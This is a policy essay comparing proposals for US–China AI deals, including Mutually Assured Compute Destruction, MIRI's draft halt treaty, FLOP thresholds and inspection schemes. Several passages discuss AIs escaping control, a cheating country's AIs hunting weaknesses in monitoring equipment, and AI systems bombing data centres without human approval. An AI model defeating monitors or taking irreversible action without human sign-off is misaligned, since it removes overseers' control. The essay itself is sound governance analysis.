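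Researchers at RAND propose making AI projects harder to damage so that rivals are less tempted to attack them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should build an AI industry that could keep operating after an attack, much as the superpowers built nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines this approach with mutual restraint.

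MAIM, by contrast, works only while data centres remain vulnerable, so its supporters see heavy protection as a provocation. The better approach depends largely on how dangerous the projects are. Resilience removes a reason for war, but it also removes a way of stopping a rival whose AI is about to escape its control. A government should prefer resilience if it thinks winning the race would not be decisive, but it has reason to keep both countries' data centres vulnerable to attack if it expects either project to end in disaster.

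### Data centres within the rival's reach

Abecassis suggests drawing the line earlier, at something easier to monitor, such as chip manufacturing or large concentrations of compute. Plan A does this by agreement and combines it with a threat that the AI Futures Project calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, or MACD. Under MACD, each country agrees in advance to make its new data centres easy for the other to disable.

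The United States would put nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada, next to the United States. Either country could then destroy the other's data centres without attacking its homeland and, ideally, without killing anyone. The chips would also run only as long as they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the rival. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would stop sending the messages and bomb the data centres.

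The aim is to return both countries to roughly where they started. Each would keep chips in "cold storage", unused and out of the rival's reach, with as much computing power as it had before the deal. If the deal broke down, both would lose what they had built since then but could bring the stored chips back into use.

A country with chip factories and a large robot workforce could soon replace destroyed data centres, so Plan A also puts factories and robots in special zones where the rival can destroy them. By the late 2030s these would make up most of the physical economy.

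The threat has some clear advantages over MAIM. Inspectors would already be inside the data centres, and each government would have agreed to the arrangement. The chips would switch themselves off if the messages stopped, so the country enforcing the deal could act without firing a weapon. It could also restart the chips after a false alarm, which would be impossible if it had bombed the data centre.

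### Detecting and destroying in time

Davidson's Forethought essay also considers whether MACD could deal with the dangerous build-up of compute it describes under Plan A. Inspectors would have to notice a breach quickly, and the rival's leaders would have to be willing to destroy the cheating country's compute and able to do so quickly.

Detection is difficult because an intelligence explosion with so much compute might be over within days. Even if inspectors noticed it halfway through, the cheating side could already have copied its new model's weights and best research to a safe place. If its data centres were then destroyed, it would still begin the next race with a large head start. Under Plan A, as described on Astral Codex Ten, every chip would go to a secure data centre that both sides audit, but the cheating side could attack the monitoring equipment. By then it might have millions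 of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses. Davidson suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse this kind of work. He admits this would be awkward, because the people who strengthen the equipment have to look for the same weaknesses.

A country that planned to cheat would also prepare for its rival's response. It might secretly disable the mechanism that switches off its chips, disrupt the rival's forces and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson would therefore ban each country from having any military presence in or near the country that hosts its data centres.

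If each "continue" message lasts a week, a cheat may have up to a week of computing left after the rival stops sending them. Messages that last only an hour let the rival shut down the cheat almost at once, but a broken cable could also bring much of the economy to a halt.

A third AI power would complicate these threats further. If Europe caught up, it might put some data centres within China's reach and others within America's. The United States could then no longer stop a European breakout alone and would have to trust China to help. China and Europe could also break out together, and the United States would be unable to stop them.

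The host countries also have interests. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticizes the plan for treating Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land rather than sovereign states. A Canadian government would have to accept valuable buildings that its closest ally might bomb. It would presumably want money, guarantees and some say in any decision to bomb them, which would slow that decision down.

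### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Davidson worries most about whether countries would be willing to carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, the United States doesn't attack Russia because Russia would attack it in return. By the same reasoning, China wouldn't destroy American data centres because the United States would then destroy China's. Fear of retaliation would therefore protect data centres even in a country that is cheating on an agreement.

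| | Nuclear deterrence | Mutually Assured Compute Destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Launching a nuclear attack | Racing to superintelligence |
| Position of the country that has to respond | It is about to lose its cities | It is still intact and very rich |
| Cost of responding | Little that it isn't already losing | Its own new data centres, factories and robots |
| What fear of retaliation discourages | The forbidden act | The response to the forbidden act |

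Suppose the United States breaks out of the deal in 2040. If China responds as agreed, both countries lose all the compute they have built since the deal began. China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much, as it did before the deal. The Americans might also have saved their newest model. If China races instead, it keeps its data centres and its economy, and starts only slightly behind. A government that mainly wants to win would therefore do better to race.

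Carrying out the threat makes sense for China only if it greatly reduces the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose winning is worth 1 to China, losing 0 and a catastrophe −C. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that if no catastrophe occurs, China has a 30% chance of winning an immediate race and a 10% chance of winning the slower race that follows the destruction of both sides' compute. The slower race has a 20% chance of catastrophe. China should carry out the threat if C is greater than the figure shown.

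| Cost to China of the destruction | If an immediate race has a 50% chance of catastrophe | If an immediate race has a 30% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (data centres only) | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| 1 (factories and robots too) | 3.6 | 11.3 |

If Chinese leaders think an immediate race would be no more dangerous than a slower one, no value of C is high enough. The threat therefore depends on both governments staying convinced for a decade or more that a fast race would probably end in disaster. Leaders and public opinion will change in that time. Davidson also notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips. Companies would fight much harder against a decision to destroy most of the physical economy.

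A threat doesn't have to be certain to deter, however, because a country considering a breakout also has to weigh what it would lose. If the loss from destruction would be three times the gain from a successful breakout, a 25% chance of destruction is enough to deter it. MACD could therefore work even if China probably wouldn't carry out its threat, provided Washington couldn't be sure of that. The threat works better against a cautious government than against one that believes its rival is about to break out anyway, since the latter may lose its data centres whatever it does.

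Davidson suggests handing the decision to very reliable AI systems as the danger grows. They would bomb the data centres as soon as they detected a breach, without human approval. That would make the threat much more believable, but governments would have to trust AI with an irreversible attack on the world economy. It would also conflict with an agreement that Bessent said Trump and Xi reached in November 2026, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI.

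### Other quarrels and uncertain alarms

In an online exchange with the AI Futures Project, a critic of the plan pointed out that a country could use the same threat in a dispute unrelated to AI. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, Beijing might destroy everyone's compute to gain an advantage. Or Beijing might refuse the deal, fearing that an unstable American president would carry out the threat over something else. Leaders who accepted the deal would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for a concrete one from their main rival.

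Judging by Davidson's figures, China seems to have more to fear from such threats than the United States. Destroying the new compute would restore America's tenfold advantage, so a US president who regretted the deal could be tempted to end it on a pretext. The damage to the attacker's own economy would normally be too great to justify this in, for example, a tariff dispute. In a war over Taiwan that damage might matter less, and each side might want to destroy the other's data centres before losing its own.

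The critic also objects that evidence of a breach could be unclear. Nuclear deterrence relies on radar stations that can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other has them. With AI, the evidence might be a disagreement among experts about whether a new training method was dangerous. The critic asks how well nuclear deterrence would have worked if a divided panel had to decide whether anyone had launched a missile. Unclear evidence would also make it easier for a government that wanted to destroy its rival's compute for some other reason to claim that it had seen a breach.

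One of the scenario's writers had argued earlier in the exchange that even a loose arrangement, with open research and MACD but no fixed procedure for settling disputes, would significantly improve on the present. That may be true compared with an unrestricted race, but it doesn't answer the objection about the alarm, which is especially serious for Davidson's automatic version. A human leader who receives a doubtful warning can call the other side to ask for an explanation, but a system fast enough to stop an explosion that lasts a few days might not allow time for the call.

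The "continue" messages partly solve this problem. After a doubtful warning, a country could withhold them for a few days while inspectors investigated, and its rival would probably do the same. Both economies would suffer but would recover if the alarm proved false, so a government might actually carry out this threat. If the cheating country had already found a way to keep its chips running without the messages, the threat wouldn't work, and the country enforcing the deal would have to decide very quickly whether to bomb the chips.

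## A worldwide halt to frontier development

Governments would have more time to respond to a breakout if everyone had stopped AI development well short of superintelligence. Plan S in *AI 2040* is such a halt, though people could keep using existing systems. The most detailed version is a fifteen-article draft treaty from MIRI, written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that the halt should last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

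The proposal calls for every country to halt because a partial halt buys little time. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### The MIRI draft treaty

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. An Executive Council, at first only those two, would set policy by consensus. A technical body would handle the details, and its director could tighten a limit immediately if waiting was dangerous. The tighter limit would expire after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

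Each country would have 120 days to bring every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared buildings that inspectors could enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors tracked each chip to a declared site, and the Council could cap yearly production. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, since the draft's appendix allows two years for finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

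The declared chips could still run existing models, but inspectors would have to confirm that they weren't training new ones. One way is to connect the chips with slow cables, because chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

The limits on training are FLOP thresholds, legal caps on the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. MIRI's researchers would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

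| Training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it | A week to two years |
| More than 10^24 | Banned | More than two years |
| More than 10^23, as further training of a model older than the treaty | Banned | More than ten weeks |

These times assume that the chips use fast, low-precision arithmetic and spend half their capacity on useful work. Somebody with 16 unmonitored chips would then need two years to reach the main limit, which is slow enough to discourage most people. But they could exceed the limit on retraining older models in less than three months, without having to declare the chips. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone can download many of them.

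The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It would ban work on better AI chips and ways of spreading a training run over many small sites. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal.

If any country tried to build superintelligence anyway, whether or not it had joined the treaty, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to sabotage or air strikes. They would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate strike as an act of aggression. MIRI also wants to encourage countries to join by giving members access to the coalition's computing power and banning imports of AI services from countries that stay out. It worries about emigration, because even a few leading researchers could greatly help a project in a country that hadn't signed.

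The two founding members, the United States and China, would be the hardest to police. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's consensus, so on a plain reading either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, gives a country no right to refuse one, though nobody has yet used the procedure. Each government would still have its own spies, and the draft lets a party attack a dangerous project before the Council reviews the decision. In a serious dispute between the two countries, enforcement would therefore depend on the threat of sabotage, as it does under MAIM.

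### Failures that MIRI concedes

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to sign such a treaty. They suggest working towards it in stages, starting with joint declarations and secure channels between officials. The incident channel that the United States and China promised each other in 2026 would be one of these early steps.

Inspectors under the treaty might miss a covert project run by a state. A few researchers working on a completely different approach to AI might need only ordinary computers, and if they succeeded, limits on chips would no longer help. The treaty also leaves most AI chips in existence, so a country that openly broke it might reach superintelligence before other countries could intervene.

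The draft restricts training but lets existing models run, which is safe only if those models can't do much to build better ones. MIRI's researchers thought this condition held in August 2025. Their most important concession is that once AI could do a large share of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor what people used it for, which would be more intrusive and might be impossible.

That warning already seems to apply. Amodei wrote in the autumn of 2026 that AI was advancing faster mainly because it was helping to build its successors. If governments signed the draft in 2027 without adding strict controls on the use of existing models, those models could continue the research the treaty bans.

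### How better algorithms erode a threshold

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year, so developers need about a sixth as many operations each year to train an equally capable model. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two, and 10^24 after about 2.6 (ln(100)/ln(6)). Developers could then stay within the limit while training a model that would have exceeded it a hundredfold when governments signed.

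MIRI's threshold of 10^24 operations probably already allows models more capable than DeepSeek's V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. MIRI's researchers set the threshold slightly below the 3 × 10^24 operations that DeepSeek had used for V3. After a year of sixfold efficiency gains, 10^24 operations achieve what 6 × 10^24 did before, or twice DeepSeek's total.

Leading models also need less compute than many outsiders thought. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, so it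 would not have covered most of that year's Claude models.

A halt should slow the erosion by banning the research that causes it. The rate of erosion greatly affects how long a threshold stays useful.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Time until 10^24 operations achieve what 10^26 does today |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues' estimate | 2.6 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues' assumption | 4.2 years |
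| 1.5-fold | Parshall's figure for a strict treaty | 11 years |
| 1.2-fold | The sixfold rate, if progress slowed to a tenth of its speed | 26 years |

Scher, one of the draft's four writers, later guessed that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Progress might fall less than effort, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas. If the pace of progress depended on the square root of effort, a tenth of the effort would still produce about a third of the progress, and the threshold would last eight years instead of 26.

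Inspectors would also have to keep lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters to keep the same capability out of reach. With threefold yearly gains, the limit would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. With sixfold gains, it would fall below half an H100 after two years. Governments would then be trying to monitor powerful home computers, which MIRI's researchers doubt is possible and think would be wrong even if it were.

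The technical body could lower the limits as methods improved, but the United States and China would both have to agree to any lasting change. It could also keep new methods out of the larger approved training runs, which may use only techniques on an official list. That would restrain companies that obey the treaty but not a covert project.

Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average doesn't show. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed about sevenfold on its own, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A similar discovery during a halt could make the limits too lax before anyone had time to revise them. But some of the most valuable methods help large models much more than small ones, so a developer working under the threshold may not get the full sixfold gain.

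### Checking a ban on research

A ban on research would keep the thresholds useful for longer, but inspectors would find it harder to check than a limit on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods they might use, some of which are not ready yet.

One difficulty is that useful experiments can be small. Peter Barnett, another MIRI researcher, studied the new methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 and found that developing about half of them had taken less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the amount that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

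However, many ideas that work well in a small model fail in a large one, and a researcher needs a large cluster to find out which ones fail. The research also requires rare skills. MIRI's researchers estimate that the people worth monitoring number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and most of them would probably obey the law.

Former frontier companies would be the easiest to watch, since inspectors know where they are. Auditors could work inside them full time, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and alert the auditors only when it found signs of banned research, which would protect trade secrets. The auditors would still have to make sure the company had shown the system all its code and hadn't found a way to fool it. They could also test the company's models for sudden, unexplained improvements, which would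 suggest banned research that the other checks had missed.

These methods don't work on a secret government laboratory, because nobody can inspect a site they haven't found. For such projects, Scher's first choice is to encourage whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crime 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the whistleblower's family. This might well expose a project eventually, but it could take years. Biopreparat ran for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected.

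AI systems that can do AI research would make a halt harder to enforce. A government could run thousands of copies of a capable model without being held back by a shortage of human experts or risking that researchers would defect. But inspectors can ethically monitor an AI much more closely than a person. Scher therefore includes methods such as searching the work of AI systems for banned research and letting declared chips run only approved models. Neither method would work on a model downloaded before the treaty and run on undeclared chips.

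### The cost to science and speech

Under the MIRI draft, governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. They might interview people who used to work on frontier AI and track their later jobs. Scher also suggests officials could review some papers before publication, and thinks penalties could plausibly include prison.

Research bans like this have precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person doesn't work for the government. The courts haven't settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on it.

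AI would be harder to keep secret than bomb design, which began inside government laboratories. The methods of modern AI are public, universities teach them, and about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. The line between banned and permitted research would also be hard to draw. If a biologist found a cheaper way to train a model that predicts protein shapes, and the same method made general-purpose models cheaper to train, officials would have to choose between allowing medical research and enforcing the treaty. Some scientists would probably avoid the whole area to avoid breaking the rules.

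Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that governments could abuse the powers the treaty gives them. They think uncontrolled development is the greater threat to freedom, because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument is strong for people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who don't will see a certain loss of freedom with no real benefit.

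The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite approach to research ideas. Kokotajlo says Plan A mostly regulates what people do with giant computing clusters, and it requires companies to publish their methods. Some readers think this gives up the most effective way to slow progress. One of them would make it illegal to start an AI laboratory, invest in one or train as an AI researcher.

### Would a halt last?

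The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a halt but writes in *Executive summary*, a reader's guide to the scenario, that even a well-run one would "plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race to ASI". The group's preferred version of Plan S is also much shorter than MIRI's.

| Plan | How long frontier development stops | New chips |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | About a year at first, then again from 2035 to 2040 | Grow very quickly |
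| The AI Futures Project's preferred Plan S | At least three to five years | Factories expand slowly under regulation |
| MIRI's draft | Until superintelligence can be made safe, perhaps decades | Inspectors track them, and the Council can cap production |

Lifland personally estimates a 35–40% chance that a deal to slow or pause AI dissolves or stops working properly within five years, though he stresses that this is very uncertain. If the risk stayed the same, a halt would have only about a 10% chance of lasting 25 years. Some treaties have lasted that long, and the risk might fall once countries got used to the arrangement. The scenario's figure of about 50% by 2040 implies that it would fall. But Lifland expects some of the decline in risk under Plan A to come from better AI, which could help governments monitor each other. He therefore guesses that a halt would be less stable than Plan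 A, but he isn't confident, because AI progress could also unsettle a deal.

People who favour a halt reply that its rule is much simpler. Under Plan S, nobody trains a more capable model until there is a very strong consensus that it would be safe. Plan A requires regulators to keep deciding which models are safe enough to build, while companies press them to approve the next one. One reader argued that scaling up under Plan A might weaken a deal by taking countries past a natural stopping point. A simple halt might also win more political support, because many voters already dislike AI and Plan A would automate much of the economy.

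Whether the race after a collapse would be worse depends heavily on how much computing power had grown in the meantime. Davidson's estimate in the Forethought essay is that, under Plan A, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take 14 hours in 2040. If the world's computing power only doubled during a ten-year halt, it would take about seven months by the same calculation. A reader of *AI 2040* objected that its version of Plan S lets chip factories keep expanding, which would lose part of this advantage. MIRI's draft preserves more of it by banning research on better chips. If such a halt collapsed, the world would return to something like the present race, unless relations between the two countries had become much worse.

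### Scaling up or standing still

The best argument for Plan A over a halt is that it makes better use of the time a deal provides. If the deal collapses after three years, Lifland writes, Plan A will have produced more capable AI systems that helped with alignment research, and researchers will have studied systems closer to the dangerous kind. Under a halt, researchers would have spent those three years working with today's models.

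Nate Soares, MIRI's president and co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts this extra help would be worth having. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Soares called the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future yet written, but predicted that people working with AI on alignment would probably "converge on wrong answers". Soares thinks the honest answer is to back away from building superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. Soares thinks Plan S "has a shot", and that the best hope for Plan A is that it produces evidence frightening enough to make leaders switch to a halt.

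Scher and colleagues write that an AI weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve alignment for superintelligence, while one capable enough to solve it may already be dangerous. Another critic points out that Plan A would need dozens of companies to apply the best safety methods correctly every time for years.

The choice between Plan A and a halt depends heavily on these judgements, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose Plan A has a 50% chance of breaking down, and the race that follows has a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe. Suppose a halt is less stable, with a 60% chance of breaking down, and the race that follows has a 70% chance of ending in catastrophe because researchers have learned less. If a catastrophe can happen only after a breakdown, the total risk is 30% under Plan A and 42% under the halt. Plan A is then the better choice unless scaling itself has more than about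 a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe before any breakdown. But if the halt is as stable as Plan A and the later race is no more dangerous, even a tiny risk from scaling makes the halt better.

Nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers. Lifland's estimate of the deal's stability and Soares's view of how alignment research would go are both guesses. Both sides agree that either plan would be much better than an uncontrolled race, and that governments would take many of the same steps first, including counting their chips and opening their data centres.

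### Dismantling the chip industry

Some critics of Plan A think a halt would be safer if governments got rid of the hardware. In the online discussion of the scenario, one critic proposed destroying a large share of existing AI chips, along with the most advanced chip factories and the machines used in them. Governments would also break up the teams that know how to build those machines. After that, they would mainly have to watch for new factories, which are much easier to detect than new algorithms.

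The main benefit is a longer warning, because a country that broke out of the agreement would first have to rebuild one of the world's most complicated industries. Scher and colleagues think this could take a decade or more. But they decided against it in their draft because they believe inspectors can track chips and check their use well enough that the longer warning isn't clearly worth losing the use of existing AI.

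Dismantling advanced chip factories seems likely to have large effects outside the AI industry, though the person who proposed it expected few apart from a stock market crash. These factories also make the processors in phones and computers, which would become scarcer and stop improving. Much of the chip industry is in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so Washington and Beijing would be asking other countries to destroy some of their most valuable companies.

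One of Plan A's writers replied that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make covert projects more dangerous. If a government hid 100,000 advanced chips under Plan A, it would gain little, because legal companies would have hundreds of millions of chips and better AI. In a world that had given up AI, the same hidden project could be the only serious one. The writer imagined negotiations over restarting AI still unfinished in 2040, when a hidden laboratory had made its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient and was a few years from automating its own research.

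When everybody else has stopped, the number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the world's total. In about a month, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times MIRI's limit. With the improved algorithms in the example, that run would match a run of 10^27 or 10^28 operations today. The AI systems still allowed would be at the level of the year the halt began, so they would be little help in defending against the resulting model.

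A hidden laboratory would have problems under a halt that it wouldn't have under Plan A. Nobody would be publishing new methods for it to copy, and it couldn't replace its chips as they wore out. If heavily used chips last only about five years, most of a stockpile from 2030 would fail by 2040 unless its owners kept many chips in storage, which would slow their research. Even a successful project would have no robot factories or spare computing clusters to take over. A halt would slow a covert project but make its success more valuable, and Plan A says it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

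The critic also expected that governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip industries would be too frightened to cheat. Another participant objected that frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, and each would still gain by slightly exceeding it. That is true if a small breach brings some advantage and little extra danger. A government that thought the next step might be fatal would not be tempted, but nobody knows exactly which step would be fatal, so two frightened governments could still disagree about how much cheating was safe.

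### When would a halt end?

MIRI's draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls against misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

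The treaty text doesn't turn these suggestions into a pass-or-fail test. The parties would hold a review every three years, but the United States and China would both have to agree to end the halt. Either country could prolong the halt indefinitely, perhaps because it was behind and expected to lose a race. A government that believed it had solved alignment but couldn't persuade the other would have a strong reason to leave the treaty.

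The first condition may also be hard to meet during a halt. Researchers could test their methods only on existing models, and success with those might not prove much about superintelligence. In an online exchange, a supporter of the halt argued that the treaty's governing body could approve new models once researchers presented convincing evidence of safety, and that people at the time would judge this better than anyone can now. A supporter of Plan A replied that a body that started approving models would be running something very like Plan A, and added that MIRI's treaty would slow practical safety research and so had no good exit plan.

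Some people on both sides hope that a long halt would allow a different solution, such as using biotechnology to produce more intelligent human researchers. That could take decades. Lifland thinks the world should probably build superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years even if a halt were very stable, because a nuclear war, a pandemic or a covert project could happen if it waited longer.

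## Disputes, changes of government and withdrawal

Disagreement about which AI is safe could end either Plan A or a halt, but it would come up more often under Plan A because companies would keep building AI. The deal could collapse over such a disagreement even if inspectors accounted for every chip and training run. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a breakdown of the deal is the second most worrying way Plan A could fail, after regulators mistakenly approving a dangerous AI.

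### A ban that one side doesn't want

In the scenario, one such dispute begins in 2031, when a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills on the job from fairly little data. Companies have to publish their research, so people all over the world soon notice. The method could be very profitable. But regulators study models before release, and their findings would be of little use if a model could learn something dangerous afterwards. A covert project could also use the method.

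In the scenario, Chinese regulators think continual learning is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi, and the two bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to ban it if the United States does too. Countries generally ban a training practice once most of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

In an online exchange with the AI Futures Project, a critic called the plan half a deal because it explains how each government could watch and destroy the other's compute, but not how the two would decide what companies may do with it. The critic argued that agreements normally narrow what the parties can fight over, and gave the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system as an example. They also doubted that the gap was an accident, since any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither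 would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

One of the scenario's writers replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had made the best choice, but would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. Kokotajlo compared the plan to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. Hundreds of officials on each side would talk constantly, and he hoped their yelling would eventually give way to a formal process run by technical experts. The critic answered that governments would hesitate to sign without such a process.

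A country needs some idea of how disputes would be settled, including those it might lose, before it makes its economy vulnerable to a rival. But a written procedure works only while the strongest members accept it. The WTO's appeals body lost the ability to hear new cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The Second World War alliance against Germany is not a reassuring model either, since it broke down within a few years of Germany's defeat.

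The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had a more definite procedure. If Iran refused to let inspectors into a suspected site, Iran and the inspectors had 14 days to settle the matter. A commission of eight members then had seven days to decide, by five votes if necessary, and Iran had three days to comply. The United States, its three European partners and the European Union together had the five votes needed. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would have no such majority, and 24 days might be too long if an intelligence explosion took two weeks.

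Governments could avoid some crises by agreeing in advance which rules apply during a dispute. MIRI's draft treaty lets a technical director tighten a limit immediately for 30 days. With a similar rule, Plan A's members could suspend work on continual learning during the dispute. Such a rule would favour the more cautious side, so a government that expected its own companies to make most of the discoveries might object.

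### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Some disputes would be about inspections, because a country that proves its compliance may also reveal its weaknesses. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models this problem with one state that could arm and another that monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating unprofitable, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting the information, in a war or an arms race, than by keeping the deal. If preventing cheating requires more openness than this limit allows, the two states can't make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

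The first condition, leaving out a small discount for future payoffs, is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

- λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds.
- τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war. It is the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance.
- G is what a successful cheat gains, compared with what it gets if the deal ends and the other state punishes it.
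- k is the cost of trying.

For example, if λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1, the chance of detection has to be at least 22%. If success were worth twice as much to the cheat, the chance would have to be at least 67%. If any monitoring with more than a 50% chance of detection would expose too many secrets, only the first deal is possible. In an AI agreement, G and λ would probably both rise as compute grew, so the agreement would need more monitoring over time, as in Gan's model.

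Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, states could always make a deal, however quickly one could win by cheating. With perfect monitoring, the cheated state would be no worse off than if it had never signed. This doesn't fully apply to Plan A, which lets compute pile up and so makes a breakout faster than it would have been without the deal.

Iraq shows that a state can look guilty when it obstructs inspectors for reasons other than hiding weapons. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The security office that had concealed the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so information about it could have helped the people the United States was helping to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded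 in 2003.

American and Soviet negotiators found a way around the same problem in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspecting missile sites at any time and place, then realised it couldn't accept such inspections at its own sites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 relied on narrower inspections. At a missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

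Data centres may be harder to inspect than missile factories. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how the overlap between civilian and military uses affects arms control. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone", where the two uses look alike and inspectors would have to see valuable secrets to tell them apart. Inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces, but examining an AI system's code, training data and uses could reveal a great deal. Vaynman and Volpe would prefer leading states and companies to agree on ways of marking military AI, such as separate hardware. That might help limit weapons, but it wouldn't stop a company from building superintelligence in a civilian data centre.

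How much inspectors would learn depends on what they have to check.

| What inspectors confirm | What they examine | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are off | The hardware | The site's size and layout |
| The chips run only finished models | Network equipment and data traffic | How heavily customers use the site |
| A training run follows the rules | Code and training data | The company's methods |
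| Nobody uses a model for banned research | Users' requests and the model's answers | Commercial and military secrets |

A complete shutdown would be the easiest to verify. Kokotajlo says governments could do it today by sending people to feel whether the chips are cold. Plan A proposes that companies publish their methods, so that inspectors have little left to steal. Kokotajlo also suggests that each side could bring a sealed device containing its own AI, which would search a data centre's records, report only whether it had found a violation, and then be destroyed. The device would be a much more complicated version of the INF sensor, and nobody has built it yet. Friedman points out that the parties would still have to trust the equipment, the rules for judging evidence, and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying.

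Chip smuggling could also cause disputes. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the Chinese government may not know where all the smuggled chips in China are. It could be honest and still fail to account for them, which would probably lead Washington to suspect a secret project.

### Who gains while the deal lasts

Even if the inspections worked perfectly, the agreement would change the balance of power it was meant to stabilise. Davidson's Forethought essay gives these shares of the world's compute in the scenario:

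| | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |

The starting figure for the United States is plausible. The Carnegie Endowment reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Kokotajlo says the United States gives up its lead in algorithms but not in compute, and that Chinese spies are probably getting the algorithms anyway. The United States does stay ahead of China in compute, but by much less.

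A president who dislikes this trend has a reason to leave the deal early. If the shares changed at a steady rate, the United States would have about 64% of the world's compute when a new president took office in January 2033, and about 47% in January 2037. China has a reason to stay, because its position improves every year the deal survives.

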